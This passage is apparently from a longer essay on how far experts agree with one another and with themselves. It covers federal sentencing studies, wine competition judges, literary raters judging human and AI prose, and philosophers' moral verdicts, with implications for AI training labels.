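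The best-known evidence comes from *The Second Circuit Sentencing Study* (1974). Partridge and Eldridge had 50 federal trial judges from the circuit, which covers New York, Connecticut and Vermont, sentence offenders using identical presentence reports, in which a probation officer describes the crime and the offender's background. Earlier researchers had compared different judges' sentences in different cases, so they had to guess how much of the variation came from the cases.

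The judges received 30 reports over six weeks. The first 20 were real reports with the names and dates changed, and they covered types of crime that accounted for 73 percent of the circuit's defendants the year before. Partridge and Eldridge asked for cases that would not strike a judge as unusual. The table shows six of these cases and omits any fine or probation that a judge added to a prison term.

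| Offence | Harshest sentence | Median sentence | Most lenient sentence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extortion or a related offence (Case 1) | 20 years in prison | 10 years in prison | 3 years in prison |
| Bank robbery | 18 years in prison | 10 years in prison | 5 years in prison |
| Income tax offence | 3 years in prison | 1 year in prison | 3 months in prison |
| Possession of narcotics | 2 years in prison | 1 year in prison | 1 year of probation |
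| Transporting stolen securities | 3 years in prison | 3 years of probation | 1 year of probation |
| Perjury | 1 year in prison | 2 years of probation and a fine | A $1,000 fine |

The spread comes from many judges, not just a few eccentric ones. In Case 1, twelve judges gave 15 years or more and another twelve gave 8 years or less. In 16 of the 20 cases, the judges split on whether the offender should go to prison at all, and in the other four they all chose prison. Without the five harshest and five most lenient sentences in each case, the judges still split over prison in 12 cases.

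The published sentences imply that two judges drawn at random agreed on whether to imprison the offender roughly 68 to 78 percent of the time, averaged over the 20 cases. This corresponds to a kappa of about 0.3 to 0.55, which is within the range for psychiatric diagnoses in the DSM-5 trials. These figures apply only to the 20 cases, which were typical of the court's work but not a random sample of it.

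Anderson, Kling and Stith (1999), in *Measuring Interjudge Sentencing Disparity*, raise two objections to experiments of this kind. One is that judges may take an imaginary sentence less seriously than a real one. Partridge and Eldridge conceded this, since a few of the sentences in their study were unlawful, but they found much the same spread when they looked only at experienced judges sentencing for familiar crimes.

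The other objection is that nobody told the judges whether to allow for parole, so a ten-year sentence might have meant ten years served to one judge and four to another. Anderson and colleagues cite a later reanalysis that traced much of the difference in sentence length to different assumptions about parole. When sentences are measured by the earliest parole date, the range in Case 1 shrinks to between 1 year and 6 years 8 months. But assumptions about parole cannot explain why some judges chose prison and others chose probation for the same person.

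### Few judges were simply harsh or lenient

Many judges were harsh in some cases and lenient in others, so the spread doesn't come simply from a mixture of tough judges and soft ones. Partridge and Eldridge ranked the sentences in 13 of the cases from 1 (harshest) to 50 and averaged each judge's ranks. Only two judges were consistently severe and only one was consistently lenient. A judge who was always in the middle would average 25.5, and 29 of the 50 judges came within three points of that. But 26 of those 29 gave one of the ten harshest sentences in at least one case and one of the ten most lenient in at least one other. One judge gave the most lenient sentence of all in one case and the second harshest in another.

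Some judges would average higher ranks than others over 13 cases by luck alone. Adjusted for this, the published averages imply that a judge's general severity accounts for only about a tenth of the variation in ranks. Most of the disagreement was therefore pattern noise, which would have remained after correcting for each judge's average severity. BI Norwegian Business School (2026) describes a newer study with a compatible result, that judges who are stricter on average are often not the stricter ones in a given case.

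The judges sentenced each offender only once, so nobody can tell how much of the pattern would have changed on another day. Partridge and Eldridge believed that each judge might well be able to give a consistent rationale for all 13 sentences, but that the rationales would differ from judge to judge.

Experience did not make the judges' sentences more alike. The 32 judges who had served for more than five years did not differ reliably from the 18 newer ones, and the experienced judges gave many of the harshest and most lenient sentences. Regular discussion didn't seem to help much either. In the Eastern District of New York, judges consulted two colleagues before every real sentence, and all ten who took part in the experiment had done so for at least two years. When they sentenced alone in the experiment, their prison terms in Case 1 still ranged from 5 to 15 years.

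In the last ten cases, Partridge and Eldridge tested whether particular issues might be causing the disagreement. They gave half the judges a version of the file that differed in one respect, such as whether the offender was addicted to heroin, had pleaded guilty or had earlier convictions. Judges disagreed about how much some of these facts should matter, but Partridge and Eldridge concluded that resolving those disagreements would hardly narrow the range of sentences, with the possible exception of disagreement about a law on young offenders.

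### A national survey of judges' sentences and aims

A later survey dealt with the parole problem by telling judges to state the time the offender should actually serve. *Sentence Decisionmaking* (Clancy, Bartolomeo and colleagues, 1981) reports interviews with 264 federal judges across the country in 1979 and analyses the sentences of 208 of them. Each judge sentenced 16 imaginary offenders who had committed bank robbery or fraud. A card listed seven facts about each case, most of them set at one of two extremes. For example, the offender had either no arrests or twelve, and the sum involved was either under $1,000 or over $100,000.

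The average prison term was seven years. Clancy and colleagues divided the variation in prison terms into three parts:

| Source of variation in prison terms | Share |
|---|---|
| Differences between the cases | 45% |
| Differences in judges' average severity | 21% |
| Interactions | 34% |

An interaction here means that one factor's effect depends on another, as when a long criminal record adds more to one judge's sentences than to another's. Clancy and colleagues attribute most of the 34 percent to judges reacting differently to the same facts, and the rest to how facts combine within a case. But the 45 percent already covers every difference between the average sentences for the 16 cases, so all of the remaining 55 percent must be disagreement between judges, including any inconsistency within a judge.

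Their figures imply a standard deviation of about 4.3 years among the sentences for a single case, and an intraclass correlation of about 0.46. The correlation would probably be lower for ordinary offenders, because the extreme facts made these cases unusually easy to tell apart. But the judges had only seven facts per card and had to imagine the rest, which may have added to the disagreement.

Clancy and colleagues also asked each judge to choose the main goal of the sentence in four of the cases. The options were deterring other people, deterring this offender, rehabilitating him, keeping him off the streets, and giving him what he deserved. A majority of judges chose the same goal in only three of the 16 cases. For one violent robbery by a young man with a long record, 30 percent of judges chose each of the most popular goals, and two judges picked at random would have chosen the same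 goal only about a quarter of the time.

Judges who wanted to keep the offender off the streets tended to give the longest prison terms, and those who hoped for rehabilitation tended to give the shortest. The judges named their goals after sentencing, so some may have been justifying a decision they had reached on other grounds. *Federal Sentencing* (1981), the final report of the same research project, adds that judges disagreed most about the importance of rehabilitation and of just deserts.

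In a smaller group of 116 judges, political ideology, region and opinions about punishment together accounted for about 40 percent of the variation in average prison terms. Liberal judges gave less prison time than conservatives, and southern judges gave more than others. Clancy and colleagues concluded that judges were partly applying their own political philosophy and core values when they sentenced. Much of the disagreement is therefore systematic, so sampling more judges would make the average more precise but wouldn't settle which goal sentencing should pursue.

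### One Polish offender and 232 candidates

A judge who has a few minutes to sentence a case described on a card may answer carelessly. Andrzej Uhl and Justin Pickett avoided this problem in *Noise in judicial decision-making* (*Criminology*, 2025) by using a Polish judicial exam, in which 232 candidates had 390 minutes to sentence the same defendant and justify the sentence at length. The court file ran to more than 100 pages, and the candidates' careers depended on the result.

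According to the Cambridge Institute of Criminology, where Uhl is a doctoral student, 54 percent of the candidates chose a suspended prison sentence, 30 percent community service, 9 percent immediate prison and 5 percent a fine. The chance that two candidates drawn at random would choose the same type of punishment is the sum of the squared shares:

0.54² + 0.30² + 0.09² + 0.05² = 0.39

Candidates would agree on the type of sentence about 39 percent of the time, and even then they might differ widely on the amount. Prison terms ran from a few months to several years. For the same theft, some candidates would have dropped the case or imposed a fine equal to the price of six Big Macs, while others would have given the thief four months in prison or 300 hours of community service.

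The 39 percent figure depends on how finely one divides the punishments. Ninety-one percent of the candidates would not have sent the offender straight to prison, so on that question alone, two candidates would agree about 84 percent of the time. Kappa can't measure agreement here because it needs several cases. With a single case, the agreement expected from the overall shares equals the observed agreement, so kappa is zero even when the candidates are nearly unanimous.

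These candidates were early in their careers. Experienced judges might be more consistent, although the Second Circuit results give little reason to expect it. An exam may also make people more conventional than they would be in court, because they could fail for an unusual sentence. The exam conditions make haste and thin information unlikely explanations for the disagreement. Uhl and Pickett blame the wide ranges of punishment that the law allows. The ranges exist so that judges can adjust for the circumstances of a crime, but they also leave room to treat identical defendants differently.

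### What sentencing guidelines changed

The United States tried to narrow those ranges. In 1984 Congress created a commission to write binding guidelines for federal judges, and the guidelines took effect in November 1987. They included a grid of 258 boxes, each with a range of sentences. A judge scored the seriousness of the offence and the offender's criminal record, then found the box where the two scores met. The judge had to choose a sentence within that box's range and could depart from it only for limited reasons. The top of each range was only about 25 percent above the bottom.

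Anderson and colleagues measured how much real sentences depended on the judge. Many courthouses assign cases to judges at random, so over time their judges receive similar mixes of offenders, and a lasting gap between the judges' average sentences must come from the judges themselves. In 1986–87, before the sentencing guidelines, the expected gap between two typical judges was 17 percent of the average sentence, or 4.9 months. In 1988–93, under the guidelines, it was 11 percent, or 3.9 months. The gap fell less in months than as a percentage because sentences had become longer overall.

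Congress also introduced many mandatory minimum sentences in those years, so the guidelines may not be responsible for all of the improvement. But differences between judges grew after they regained their discretion, which is further evidence that the guidelines had some effect. The Supreme Court made the guidelines advisory in 2005, and decisions in 2007 gave judges still more freedom. Yang (2013), in *Have Inter-Judge Sentencing Disparities Increased in an Advisory Guidelines Regime?*, compared the periods using records of more than 600,000 defendants. Before 2005, a judge one standard deviation harsher than average, which means harsher than about five colleagues in six, gave sentences 2.6 months longer than the average judge did. After the 2007 decisions, the difference was 5.3 months.

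Large gaps between judges remain in some courthouses. TRAC's *Equal Justice and Sentencing Practices Among Federal District Court Judges* compared 873 judges in 159 courthouses from 2016 to 2020. In half of the courthouses, the median sentences of the harshest and most lenient judges differed by 16 months or more. The difference was 64 months in Philadelphia and zero in seven courthouses. These gaps are much larger than the ones Anderson and colleagues found, partly because TRAC compared the two most extreme judges in each courthouse instead of two typical ones.

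All three studies compare judges' overall sentencing levels, so they don't measure the pattern noise that made up most of the disagreement in the Second Circuit. The guidelines presumably reduced pattern noise too, since they limited the sentence in each case, but these studies can't show by how much.

Written rules don't always make sentencing more consistent. *A failed attempt to radically reduce inter-court sentencing disparities by legislation* describes a Polish reform that did not make sentences consistent across courts. Developers who write standards for AI raters should therefore check whether the raters agree more often afterwards.

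### What critics of the guidelines thought was lost

Many judges disliked mandatory guidelines. In a 1996 survey cited by Anderson and colleagues, 73 percent of federal trial judges said they were unnecessary. In a 2010 survey cited by Yang, 75 percent thought the advisory system served the purposes of sentencing best, and 3 percent preferred the mandatory one. Judge Stephen Trott wrote, after years of experience with the guidelines, that "the cure is worse than the disease". He had earlier urged the commission to leave judges little discretion, when he was a senior official in the Justice Department.

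Critics mainly objected that the rules made judges treat different offenders alike. Before the guidelines, a judge could take into account that a convicted executive had already lost a career and a reputation. Some economists argued that without this discretion, judges would punish such people too heavily overall. Others would say that a rich offender's lost earnings should not shorten the sentence. The guidelines produced agreement by choosing one side of disputes like this, so the agreement doesn't show that the side was right.

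A second worry was that discretion would move from judges to prosecutors. One prosecutor may choose a charge that carries at least ten years, while another would choose one that leads to five. Two judges who then apply the grid in the same way will agree, but the sentence will still depend on which prosecutor handled the case.

Clancy and colleagues answered the worry that guidelines threaten individualised justice by arguing that judges who sentence without them already follow "self-made guidelines" based on their own values. These values differ from judge to judge, so offenders get individual treatment partly because they get different judges. I can't settle this dispute from the agreement figures, because they don't show how much of the variation that guidelines would remove was a response to something important about the offender.

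The choice of measure can also hide the dispute. In 1991 the commission reported that the guidelines had reduced unwarranted disparity, but it had used the guidelines' own sentencing factors to decide which cases were similar. Anderson and colleagues point out that this result could show only that sentences now followed the guidelines more closely. A developer who writes a rubric and then measures how well raters apply it can make the same mistake.

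### Guilt, law and punishment

In every experiment described here, the judges chose a sentence for an offender whose guilt was already settled. They did not have to decide whether the man had robbed the bank, or whether what he did counted as robbery. Judges can disagree about those questions too, but their disagreement over sentences is little evidence of how often courts reach different verdicts.

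Whether the defendant committed the crime is a question of fact, and it has an answer even if nobody ever finds it. *Judicial Decision-Making* (Engel, 2022) surveys experiments in which people misjudge such questions, for example by giving weight to a confession they know the police coerced. In one experiment, panels of judges made fewer errors than single judges, and counting their votes was enough to get the benefit. We would expect this if many of the errors were random.

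The law is partly open to interpretation, but judges share texts, precedents and training, and a higher court can impose an answer. Shared training may limit the influence of personal values. In one experiment that Engel cites, laypeople's decisions followed their attitudes on controversial policy issues, while professional judges' decisions did not. But when researchers gave judges complete files for a fictitious case, irrelevant personal characteristics of the defendant strongly affected their decisions.

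Before the guidelines, federal law usually set only a maximum sentence, and higher courts hardly ever reviewed a sentence below it. Within that limit, the judge had to decide what punishment is for, how much the offender deserved, and whether mercy was worth some risk to others. These are moral questions, and philosophers debate the first two in the same terms as judges, retribution and deterrence. Judges also have to predict things such as whether the offender will commit another crime, so some of their disagreement is about facts. But the link between judges' values and the prison terms they impose suggests that much of it is moral.

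This complicates the use of sentencing as a companion in guilt for ethics. An opponent can say that judges disagree about sentences precisely where sentencing becomes ethics, so sentencing is not a separate field with the same fault. A more modest reply is that judges agreed that every one of these offenders should face some penalty, and in the survey the facts of the case still explained almost half of the variation in prison terms. So there was a shared standard for a model to learn, though it would not have settled whether the perjurer should go to prison.

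## Do wine judges and literary critics agree with one another, or with themselves?

Many people think of wine and literature as matters of taste, so it would not be surprising if experts in these fields agreed less than physicians do. Wine tasting also lets researchers test whether experts agree with themselves, which the sentencing experiments did not allow. A sentencing judge who reads the same offender's file twice will probably recognise it, but an organiser can pour one wine into several glasses without telling the tasters.

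### One wine in three glasses

Robert Hodgson, a retired professor, ran this test at the California State Fair's wine competition from 2005 to 2008 and described it in *An Examination of Judge Reliability at a major U.S. Wine Competition* (2008). Between 65 and 70 expert judges took part each year, in panels of four. Each panel tasted a set of 30 wines that included triplicates, three glasses of the same wine from the same bottle.

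Only about 10 percent of the judges scored the same wine within one medal group each time they tasted it. Another 10 percent sometimes gave the same wine a bronze in one glass and a gold in another. Judges were more consistent about the wines they disliked than about the ones they liked.

Medal boundaries can exaggerate inconsistency. *Stochastic error and biases remain in blind wine ratings* (Bodington, 2023) gives the International Organisation of Vine and Wine's thresholds as 80 points for bronze, 85 for silver and 90 for gold. A judge who gave the same wine 84 points and then 85 would be very consistent but would still award two different medals. The cutoffs for lung cancer slides create the same problem. But a swing from bronze to gold takes at least six points.

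The three glasses may also have tasted different. Alcohol and other compounds evaporate from an open glass, and a taster's palate tires. Bodington mentions judges who feel tempted to score a dry, acidic wine highly because it is refreshing after several sweeter and stronger ones. In one experiment he cites, a wine's place in the sequence influenced knowledgeable tasters more than it did novices, so expertise doesn't seem to protect judges from this inconsistency.

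### Thirteen competitions

Hodgson (2009) then compared the awards that more than 4,000 wines received in 13 US competitions. Of the 2,440 wines entered in more than three competitions, 47 percent won at least one gold medal, but 84 percent of these gold medallists won no award in at least one other competition. Wines that won gold in one competition were no more likely than others to win gold in another.

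A lottery would produce similar numbers. If every competition gave gold medals to a random 15 percent of its entries, the share of wines that won at least one gold in four attempts would be

1 − 0.85⁴ = 0.48

The organiser of a Los Angeles competition called Hodgson's findings "hogwash", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Findings of wine contest study hard for critics to swallow*.

Judges may still be able to tell good wine from bad, despite these findings. Wineries presumably don't pay to enter wines they consider poor, so the entries are probably similar in quality, which lowers any correlation between scores. Judges are more consistent about what they dislike, so competitions may reject faulty wines fairly reliably and then choose among the rest almost at random.

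Individual judges at a single competition agree better than this. Bodington shows that at the California State Fair in 2019, the correlations between pairs of judges mostly fell between 0.3 and 0.7. The verdicts of different competitions hardly matched, even though a panel's verdict should be steadier than one person's. One likely reason is that judges on the same panel drink from the same bottle at about the same time. If the wine has been open too long, or follows a very sweet one, all of them taste the effect. Their agreement then partly reflects the tasting conditions, which another competition won't reproduce. Officials at different competitions may also want different things from their judges, and some judges told Bodington that officials had asked them for more gold medals.

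### Wine beside six professions

Ashton (2012) collected earlier studies of experienced wine judges and compared them with research on medicine, clinical psychology, business, auditing, personnel management and meteorology. For wine, the mean correlation was 0.50 between a judge's repeated scores and 0.34 between different judges' scores. In the other six fields, the mean correlation between different people's judgments ranged from 0.37 in clinical psychology to 0.75 in meteorology. In every field, people agreed with themselves more than with one another.

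Meteorologists find out the next day whether it rained, while clinical psychologists seldom learn for certain whether a judgment was right. The ranking therefore fits the pattern in pathology, where agreement was highest on invasive cancer, the diagnosis with the clearest feedback. Wine judges rank last, but only 0.03 below clinical psychologists. A gap that small means little because the correlations come from different studies, some of which probably used more varied cases than others.

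Ashton's two averages for wine can also be used to estimate roughly why judges disagree. Suppose each score is the sum of a response that all judges share, a stable personal taste, and a random part that changes from glass to glass. The correlation between two judges is then the share of the variation that comes from the shared response. The correlation between one judge's repeated scores also includes the share that comes from personal taste, so subtracting the first correlation from the second gives the share due to taste.

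| Source of variation in wine scores | Calculation | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Response that all judges share | 0.34 | 34% |
| Stable personal taste | 0.50 − 0.34 | 16% |
| Random variation | 1 − 0.50 | 50% |

On this estimate, random variation is about three times as large as differences in taste. The exact shares are unreliable because the studies behind the averages used different judges and different wines. Correlations also leave out differences in how generous judges are overall. Even so, differences in taste, the usual explanation for disagreement about wine, seem to account for the smaller part of it.

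Ashton also found that a panel's average scores are much more consistent than individual judges' scores. Averaging partly cancels both the judges' random errors and their personal tastes, so the result reflects what the judges have in common and may not match what any one of them likes.

Averaging judges' scores can't remove an influence that affects the whole panel in the same way, which may be why competitions that used panels still gave different results. Judges may also agree because they all follow the same cue. UC Davis summarises a study of 571 tasters, 64 percent of whom told red wines apart better than white ones. The researchers suspected that judges of red wine relied partly on colour. Colour does tend to go with flavour in reds, so using it is reasonable, but judges who relied on it would look consistent even if they tasted inconsistently.

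### Poems and stories

Psychologists who study creativity often measure it with the consensual assessment technique, which Teresa Amabile developed in the 1980s. Experts in a field independently compare a set of works and rate each one relative to the others, without a rubric. The researcher treats the average of their ratings as the measure of each work's creativity.

In *A Comparison of Expert and Nonexpert Raters Using the Consensual Assessment Technique*, Kaufman, Baer and colleagues (2008) had ten published poets and 106 other students rate 205 short poems about science fiction, each written by a college student in ten minutes. In *Expertise, Domains, and the Consensual Assessment Technique*, Kaufman, Baer and Cole (2009) did the same with 203 short stories, using ten published writers and what appears to be the same group of 106 students.

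Both studies report coefficient alpha, which estimates how consistent a panel's average rating is. Alpha rises with the number of raters, so a high value doesn't mean any two raters agree closely. The table gives alpha for panels of ten and the correlation between two raters that each alpha implies under the standard formula for averaging.

| | Poems | Stories |
|---|---|---|
| Alpha, ten experts | 0.83 | 0.92 |
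| Alpha, ten students | 0.58 | 0.53 |
| Implied correlation between two experts | about 0.3 | about 0.55 |
| Implied correlation between two students | about 0.12 | about 0.10 |
| Correlation between the experts' average and all the students' average | 0.22 | 0.71 |

Experts agreed with one another far more than students, who hardly agreed at all. Two poets agreed about as well as two wine judges in Ashton's review, and two fiction writers agreed better.

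Averaging the students' ratings made up for their inconsistency but did not always bring them closer to the experts'. With all the student raters included, alpha was 0.94 for the poems, higher than the poets' 0.83, so another hundred students would have produced almost the same ranking. Yet this ranking bore very little resemblance to the poets', because the two groups were applying different standards. Adding more students would only have measured the students' standard more precisely. For the stories, the large group of students came much closer to the experts. Kaufman and colleagues suggest this is because most students read fiction and few read poetry.

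The researchers found the poets through a website for alumni of a poetry workshop, and the poets may have agreed partly because they picked up the same taste at the workshop. The works were also quick student exercises, and it may be easier to agree on which of those show any talent than on which of two accomplished poets is better.

The technique can't show that the experts are wrong, since it defines creativity as whatever they collectively judge to be creative. Kaufman and colleagues accept that later generations may reject the experts' judgment.

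People can learn an expert standard from examples, at least for some tasks. In an experiment by Dollinger and Shafran, cited in the story study, five people with a background in psychology first looked at drawings alongside experts' ratings of those drawings. They then rated 20 drawings, and their ratings correlated at 0.87 to 0.90 with those of five artists. The experiment was small and had no untrained group for comparison, so we don't know how much the examples helped.

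A language model can also match an expert standard better than untrained people can. Sawicki, Grzes and colleagues (2025) measured the quality of 90 poems by where they had been published. Claude 3 Opus, which Anthropic released in 2024, compared the poems in small batches, and its ranking correlated with this measure at 0.87. The best result from non-experts was 0.38. Editors chose which poems to publish, so the model had apparently learned something about their preferences, though its training data may also have included some of the published poems.

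### Professional writers judging human and AI prose

In more recent work, readers chose between two passages instead of scoring each one. For *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books* (2025), Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon recruited 28 writers, nearly all from leading American master's programmes in creative writing. Both the writers and language models wrote passages of up to 450 words imitating 50 award-winning authors. The writers and 516 college-educated general readers then compared pairs of passages, one human and one AI, without knowing which was which. No writer judged their own work.

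The researchers asked readers either which passage in a pair was better written or which was closer to the original author's style. Three writers and about 20 general readers judged each pair. The AI passages came from 2024 models. In one condition, the researchers gave the models instructions and sample passages. In the other, they fine-tuned GPT-4o (trained it further) on a single author's complete works.

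The table gives Fleiss' kappa for each group. The last two columns show the pairwise agreement that the published kappas and preferences imply.

| Question and type of AI passage | Kappa, writers | Kappa, general readers | Agreement, writers | Agreement, general readers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quality, instructions only | 0.41 | 0.08 | 77% | 55% |
| Style, instructions only | 0.58 | 0.10 | 83% | 55% |
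| Quality, fine-tuned | 0.67 | 0.12 | 84% | 63% |
| Style, fine-tuned | 0.54 | 0.26 | 82% | 76% |

Two writers agreed about four times out of five on which passage was better written. Their kappas are in the same range as those for schizophrenia and PTSD in the DSM-5 trials, but the tasks are so different that the similarity may be a coincidence. General readers agreed on quality only slightly more often than they would have by chance.

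The writers seem to have been judging the prose itself, not just identifying which passages were AI-written. A shared dislike of AI habits may explain some of their agreement. When the models had only instructions to go on, writers tended to reject the passages that an AI-detection program rated most likely to be AI-written, and the density of clichés accounted for part of this effect. But fine-tuning removed most of these habits, and the writers' agreement about quality did not fall. They chose the human passage about 74 percent of the time when the models had only instructions, but chose the AI passage 58 percent of the time after fine-tuning.

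Any two general readers barely agreed, but as a group they chose the fine-tuned AI passage as better written 70 percent of the time. As with the students who rated poems, a weak shared tendency becomes visible when there are enough raters.

Writers and general readers also gave different reasons. Chakrabarty and Dhillon (2026), in *Can Good Writing Be Generative?*, analysed the explanations that the 28 writers and 131 lay readers gave for their choices. Lay readers mostly mentioned flow, organisation and clarity. The writers discussed the narrator's voice, characters' inner lives, imagery and syntax, and how these served the passage's meaning. *The Reader is the Metric* (2025), which tries to explain why earlier studies reached opposite conclusions about AI fiction, likewise divides readers into two main types. One type, largely lay readers, prioritises readability and rich vocabulary. Some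 of the disagreement between experts and the public is therefore systematic, and a developer who pooled their judgments would be mixing two standards.

Agreement among experts may also depend on what they are reading. In *Can Artificial Intelligence Write Like Borges?* (2025), literary experts rated very short stories in Spanish. They agreed most about two stories by an established author, which they also rated more highly, and less about stories by an emerging writer. Wine judges, by contrast, were most consistent with themselves about wines they disliked. A handful of stories is too few to show whether literature differs from wine in this way.

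### What can a model learn from an inconsistent judge?

If a judge's repeated scores correlate at 0.50, half of the variation in those scores is stable and half is random, and no model could predict the random half. If a model learned the stable half perfectly, its predictions would correlate with the judge's next score at about 0.71, the square root of 0.50. It would predict that score better than the judge's previous score does, because the previous score contains random error of its own. But the model would need enough examples to separate the judge's taste from the random error in each tasting. If a judge's repeated scores didn't correlate at all, a model could learn nothing from them, even with thousands of examples.

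A model can learn much more easily from critics who disagree with one another but never with themselves than from critics who contradict themselves. Suppose one critic always prefers spare prose and another ornate. They would choose differently whenever a spare passage was paired with an ornate one, so a study of their agreement would make literary judgment look arbitrary. But a model could learn either critic's taste almost perfectly from that critic's own choices. If the developer pooled the choices without recording who made them, half would favour each style and the model would learn neither taste. Even with separate records, the developer would still have to decide whose taste the model should follow.

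The studies of poems, stories and AI prose did not measure how consistently readers repeated their own judgments, so they can't show which kind of disagreement exists among ordinary readers. Chakrabarty and colleagues attribute the general readers' low agreement to diverse tastes, but inattention would produce the same kappas. The general readers earned about $15 an hour, while the writers earned at least $75 for every ten comparisons. Kaufman's students, who apparently had about 200 poems and 200 stories to rate, received course credit. Part of the gap between experts and novices may therefore reflect effort rather than expertise.

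Even a stable taste may depend on what the judge knows about the work. Bodington cites an experiment in which judges scored New Jersey wines higher when the researcher told them that the wines came from California. Something similar may happen with prose. When Chakrabarty and Dhillon interviewed 21 of the writers and revealed that AI had written passages they had preferred, some began to question their criteria for good writing, and many said that they could no longer confidently tell good AI writing from human work. Asking them to judge the same passages again, first without and then with the source revealed, would show how much of their original preference remained.

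## How much do philosophers and clinical ethicists agree about moral questions?

Experts in ethics include moral philosophers, who study moral questions for a living, and clinical ethicists, who advise hospital staff and families on hard decisions about patients. Researchers have examined whether these experts give the same verdicts, whether their verdicts stay stable when the order or wording of the cases changes, and whether they recognise the same reasoning as good. The results differ so much across these three questions that a claim that ethicists disagree should specify what they disagree about.

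### Moral theories

The best evidence on philosophers' views is a survey from October and November 2020, reported in *Philosophers on Philosophy* (Bourget and Chalmers, 2023). Bourget and Chalmers invited 7,685 philosophers, and 1,785 of them (23 percent) completed the survey. They invited regular staff of philosophy departments in six English-speaking countries and philosophers elsewhere who publish in English.

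One survey question was about the main theories of right and wrong. Consequentialists hold that the right act is the one with the best consequences. Deontologists hold that some duties bind us even when breaking them would do more good. Virtue ethicists start from what a person of good character would do. Of the respondents, 31 percent accepted or leaned toward consequentialism, 32 percent deontology and 37 percent virtue ethics, while 18 percent gave some other answer. The shares add up to more than 100 percent because respondents could endorse several theories, and about 15 percent did.

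If we count only people who endorsed exactly one theory, the shares fall to 21, 20 and 25 percent of respondents. Two philosophers drawn at random from this group would hold the same theory 34 percent of the time, compared with 33 percent if each had picked one of the three theories at random. A developer who waited for experts to agree on a moral theory would therefore never start collecting labels.

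### Verdicts on particular questions

Philosophers agree much more about what to do. The survey asked about two famous cases. In the trolley case, a runaway trolley is about to kill five people, and someone can switch it onto a side track where it will kill one person. In the footbridge case, the only way to save the five is to push a man off a bridge into the trolley's path. The survey also asked about first-trimester abortion, capital punishment, human genetic engineering and eating animals.

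The last two columns of the table give the chance that two random respondents agree, which is the sum of the squared shares. The columns differ in how they treat respondents who chose neither listed answer.

| Question | Majority or leading answer | Opposite answer | Other | Agreement, leaving out "other" | Agreement, if "other" never matches |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trolley | Switch, 63% | Don't switch, 13% | 23% | 71% | 42% |
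| Footbridge | Don't push, 56% | Push, 22% | 22% | 60% | 36% |
| Abortion | Permissible, 82% | Impermissible, 13% | 5% | 76% | 68% |
| Capital punishment | Impermissible, 75% | Permissible, 18% | 7% | 69% | 60% |
| Genetic engineering | Permissible, 64% | Impermissible, 19% | 16% | 64% | 45% |
| Eating meat | Permissible, 48% | Impermissible, 45% | 10% | 50% | 43% |

The treatment of "other" matters most for the two trolley cases. Bourget and Chalmers had already removed people who skipped a question or did not know the issue well enough, so "other" means that a philosopher understood the question and still declined both answers. According to PhilPapers, the philosophy index behind the survey, 8 percent were undecided on the trolley case, 6 percent thought there was no fact of the matter, 5 percent found the question too unclear, and the rest combined the answers or supplied their own. PhilPapers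 also records that nine people wrote some version of "jump" for the footbridge case. In the trolley case, several wrote that switching was permissible. The survey had asked what one *ought* to do, so philosophers who think either choice is acceptable had no good way to answer.

The column without "other" better measures conflict between verdicts, because an undecided philosopher doesn't contradict anybody. The last column is closer to what a developer would face if they needed a usable label from every rater. Philosophers don't come close to unanimity on either measure, but a large majority gives the same answer on abortion and capital punishment.

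The number of options also affects how often people agree, as it did for the Polish candidates' sentences. The survey actually offered three positions on eating animal products. Of those who answered, 48 percent thought it permissible to eat both meat and products such as milk and eggs, 27 percent objected only to meat, and 18 percent objected to both. Two philosophers who each chose one of these answers would agree only 39 percent of the time. Specialists in normative ethics answered similarly, with 49 percent objecting to eating meat, compared with 45 percent of all respondents.

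Kappa is about 0.29 if we treat the six questions as a small dataset, leave out "other", and count "yes" as the answer that the act is permissible or required. It rises to about 0.38 if we drop the questions on genetic engineering and meat. The increase comes entirely from changing which questions we include.

The choice of questions makes philosophers look more divided on ethics than they are. Bourget and Chalmers wanted questions that were familiar and suited to multiple choice, and moral questions become familiar to philosophers largely by being disputed. The survey left out uncontroversial questions, such as whether it is wrong to torture a stranger for fun. Ethics is also not unusually divisive for philosophy. Again leaving out "other" answers, two respondents would agree 53 percent of the time on whether the mind is physical and 66 percent of the time on whether God exists, both less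 often than on abortion or capital punishment.

The respondents were also fairly similar to one another. Four in five said they worked in the analytic tradition, which dominates in English-speaking universities, and more than half worked in the United States. Their shared training may have made them agree more than a broader group of thinkers would. About 1,100 people answered the questions on abortion and capital punishment, many of whom had chosen to answer more than the required 50 questions.

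### Disagreement with a pattern

The answers to the two trolley cases are related in a way that random error could not produce. Of the 1,401 philosophers PhilPapers classified on both cases, 690 endorsed switching but not pushing, 370 endorsed both, 334 endorsed neither, and only 7 endorsed pushing but not switching. If the two answers were unrelated, about 92 would have been in that last group.

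Each of the three common combinations makes sense as a moral outlook. People who endorse both switching and pushing presumably care most about the number of deaths. Those who endorse only switching see a difference between redirecting a threat and using a man's body to stop it, and those who endorse neither may object to killing the one person in any way. Almost everyone thinks pushing is at least as hard to justify as switching, including people who disagree about both verdicts. Much of the disagreement is therefore systematic, and a dataset with only the majority verdict on each case would record just one of these outlooks.

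### Do the verdicts hold still?

Bourget and Chalmers's comparison of the 2009 and 2020 PhilPapers surveys measures net change, so it doesn't show how many individual philosophers changed their minds. Among people who took part in both years, most positions had gained or lost less than two percentage points, and Bourget and Chalmers took this to support the common impression that philosophers rarely change their minds. But if 10 percent of philosophers had moved from "switch" to "don't switch" on the trolley problem and another 10 percent had moved the other way, the net change would have been zero.

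Experiments give a less flattering picture. In *Professional Philosophers’ Susceptibility to Order Effects and Framing Effects*, Schwitzgebel and Cushman tested 497 people with graduate degrees in philosophy, nearly all of them PhDs, and 921 academics from other fields. Each participant judged two cases about a runaway boxcar in random order. One was the switch case, and in the other the participant could save five people by pushing a hiker into the boxcar's path or by dropping someone there through a trapdoor. Participants rated each act from 1 (extremely good) to 7 (extremely bad), with 4 as neutral.

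Across all participants, order alone moved the average rating of switching from slightly good (3.2) when it came first to slightly bad (4.2) when it came second. Ratings of pushing changed less, from 5.5 when it came first to 5.2 when it came second. People who had just condemned pushing a man to his death seem to have carried some of that disapproval over to switching.

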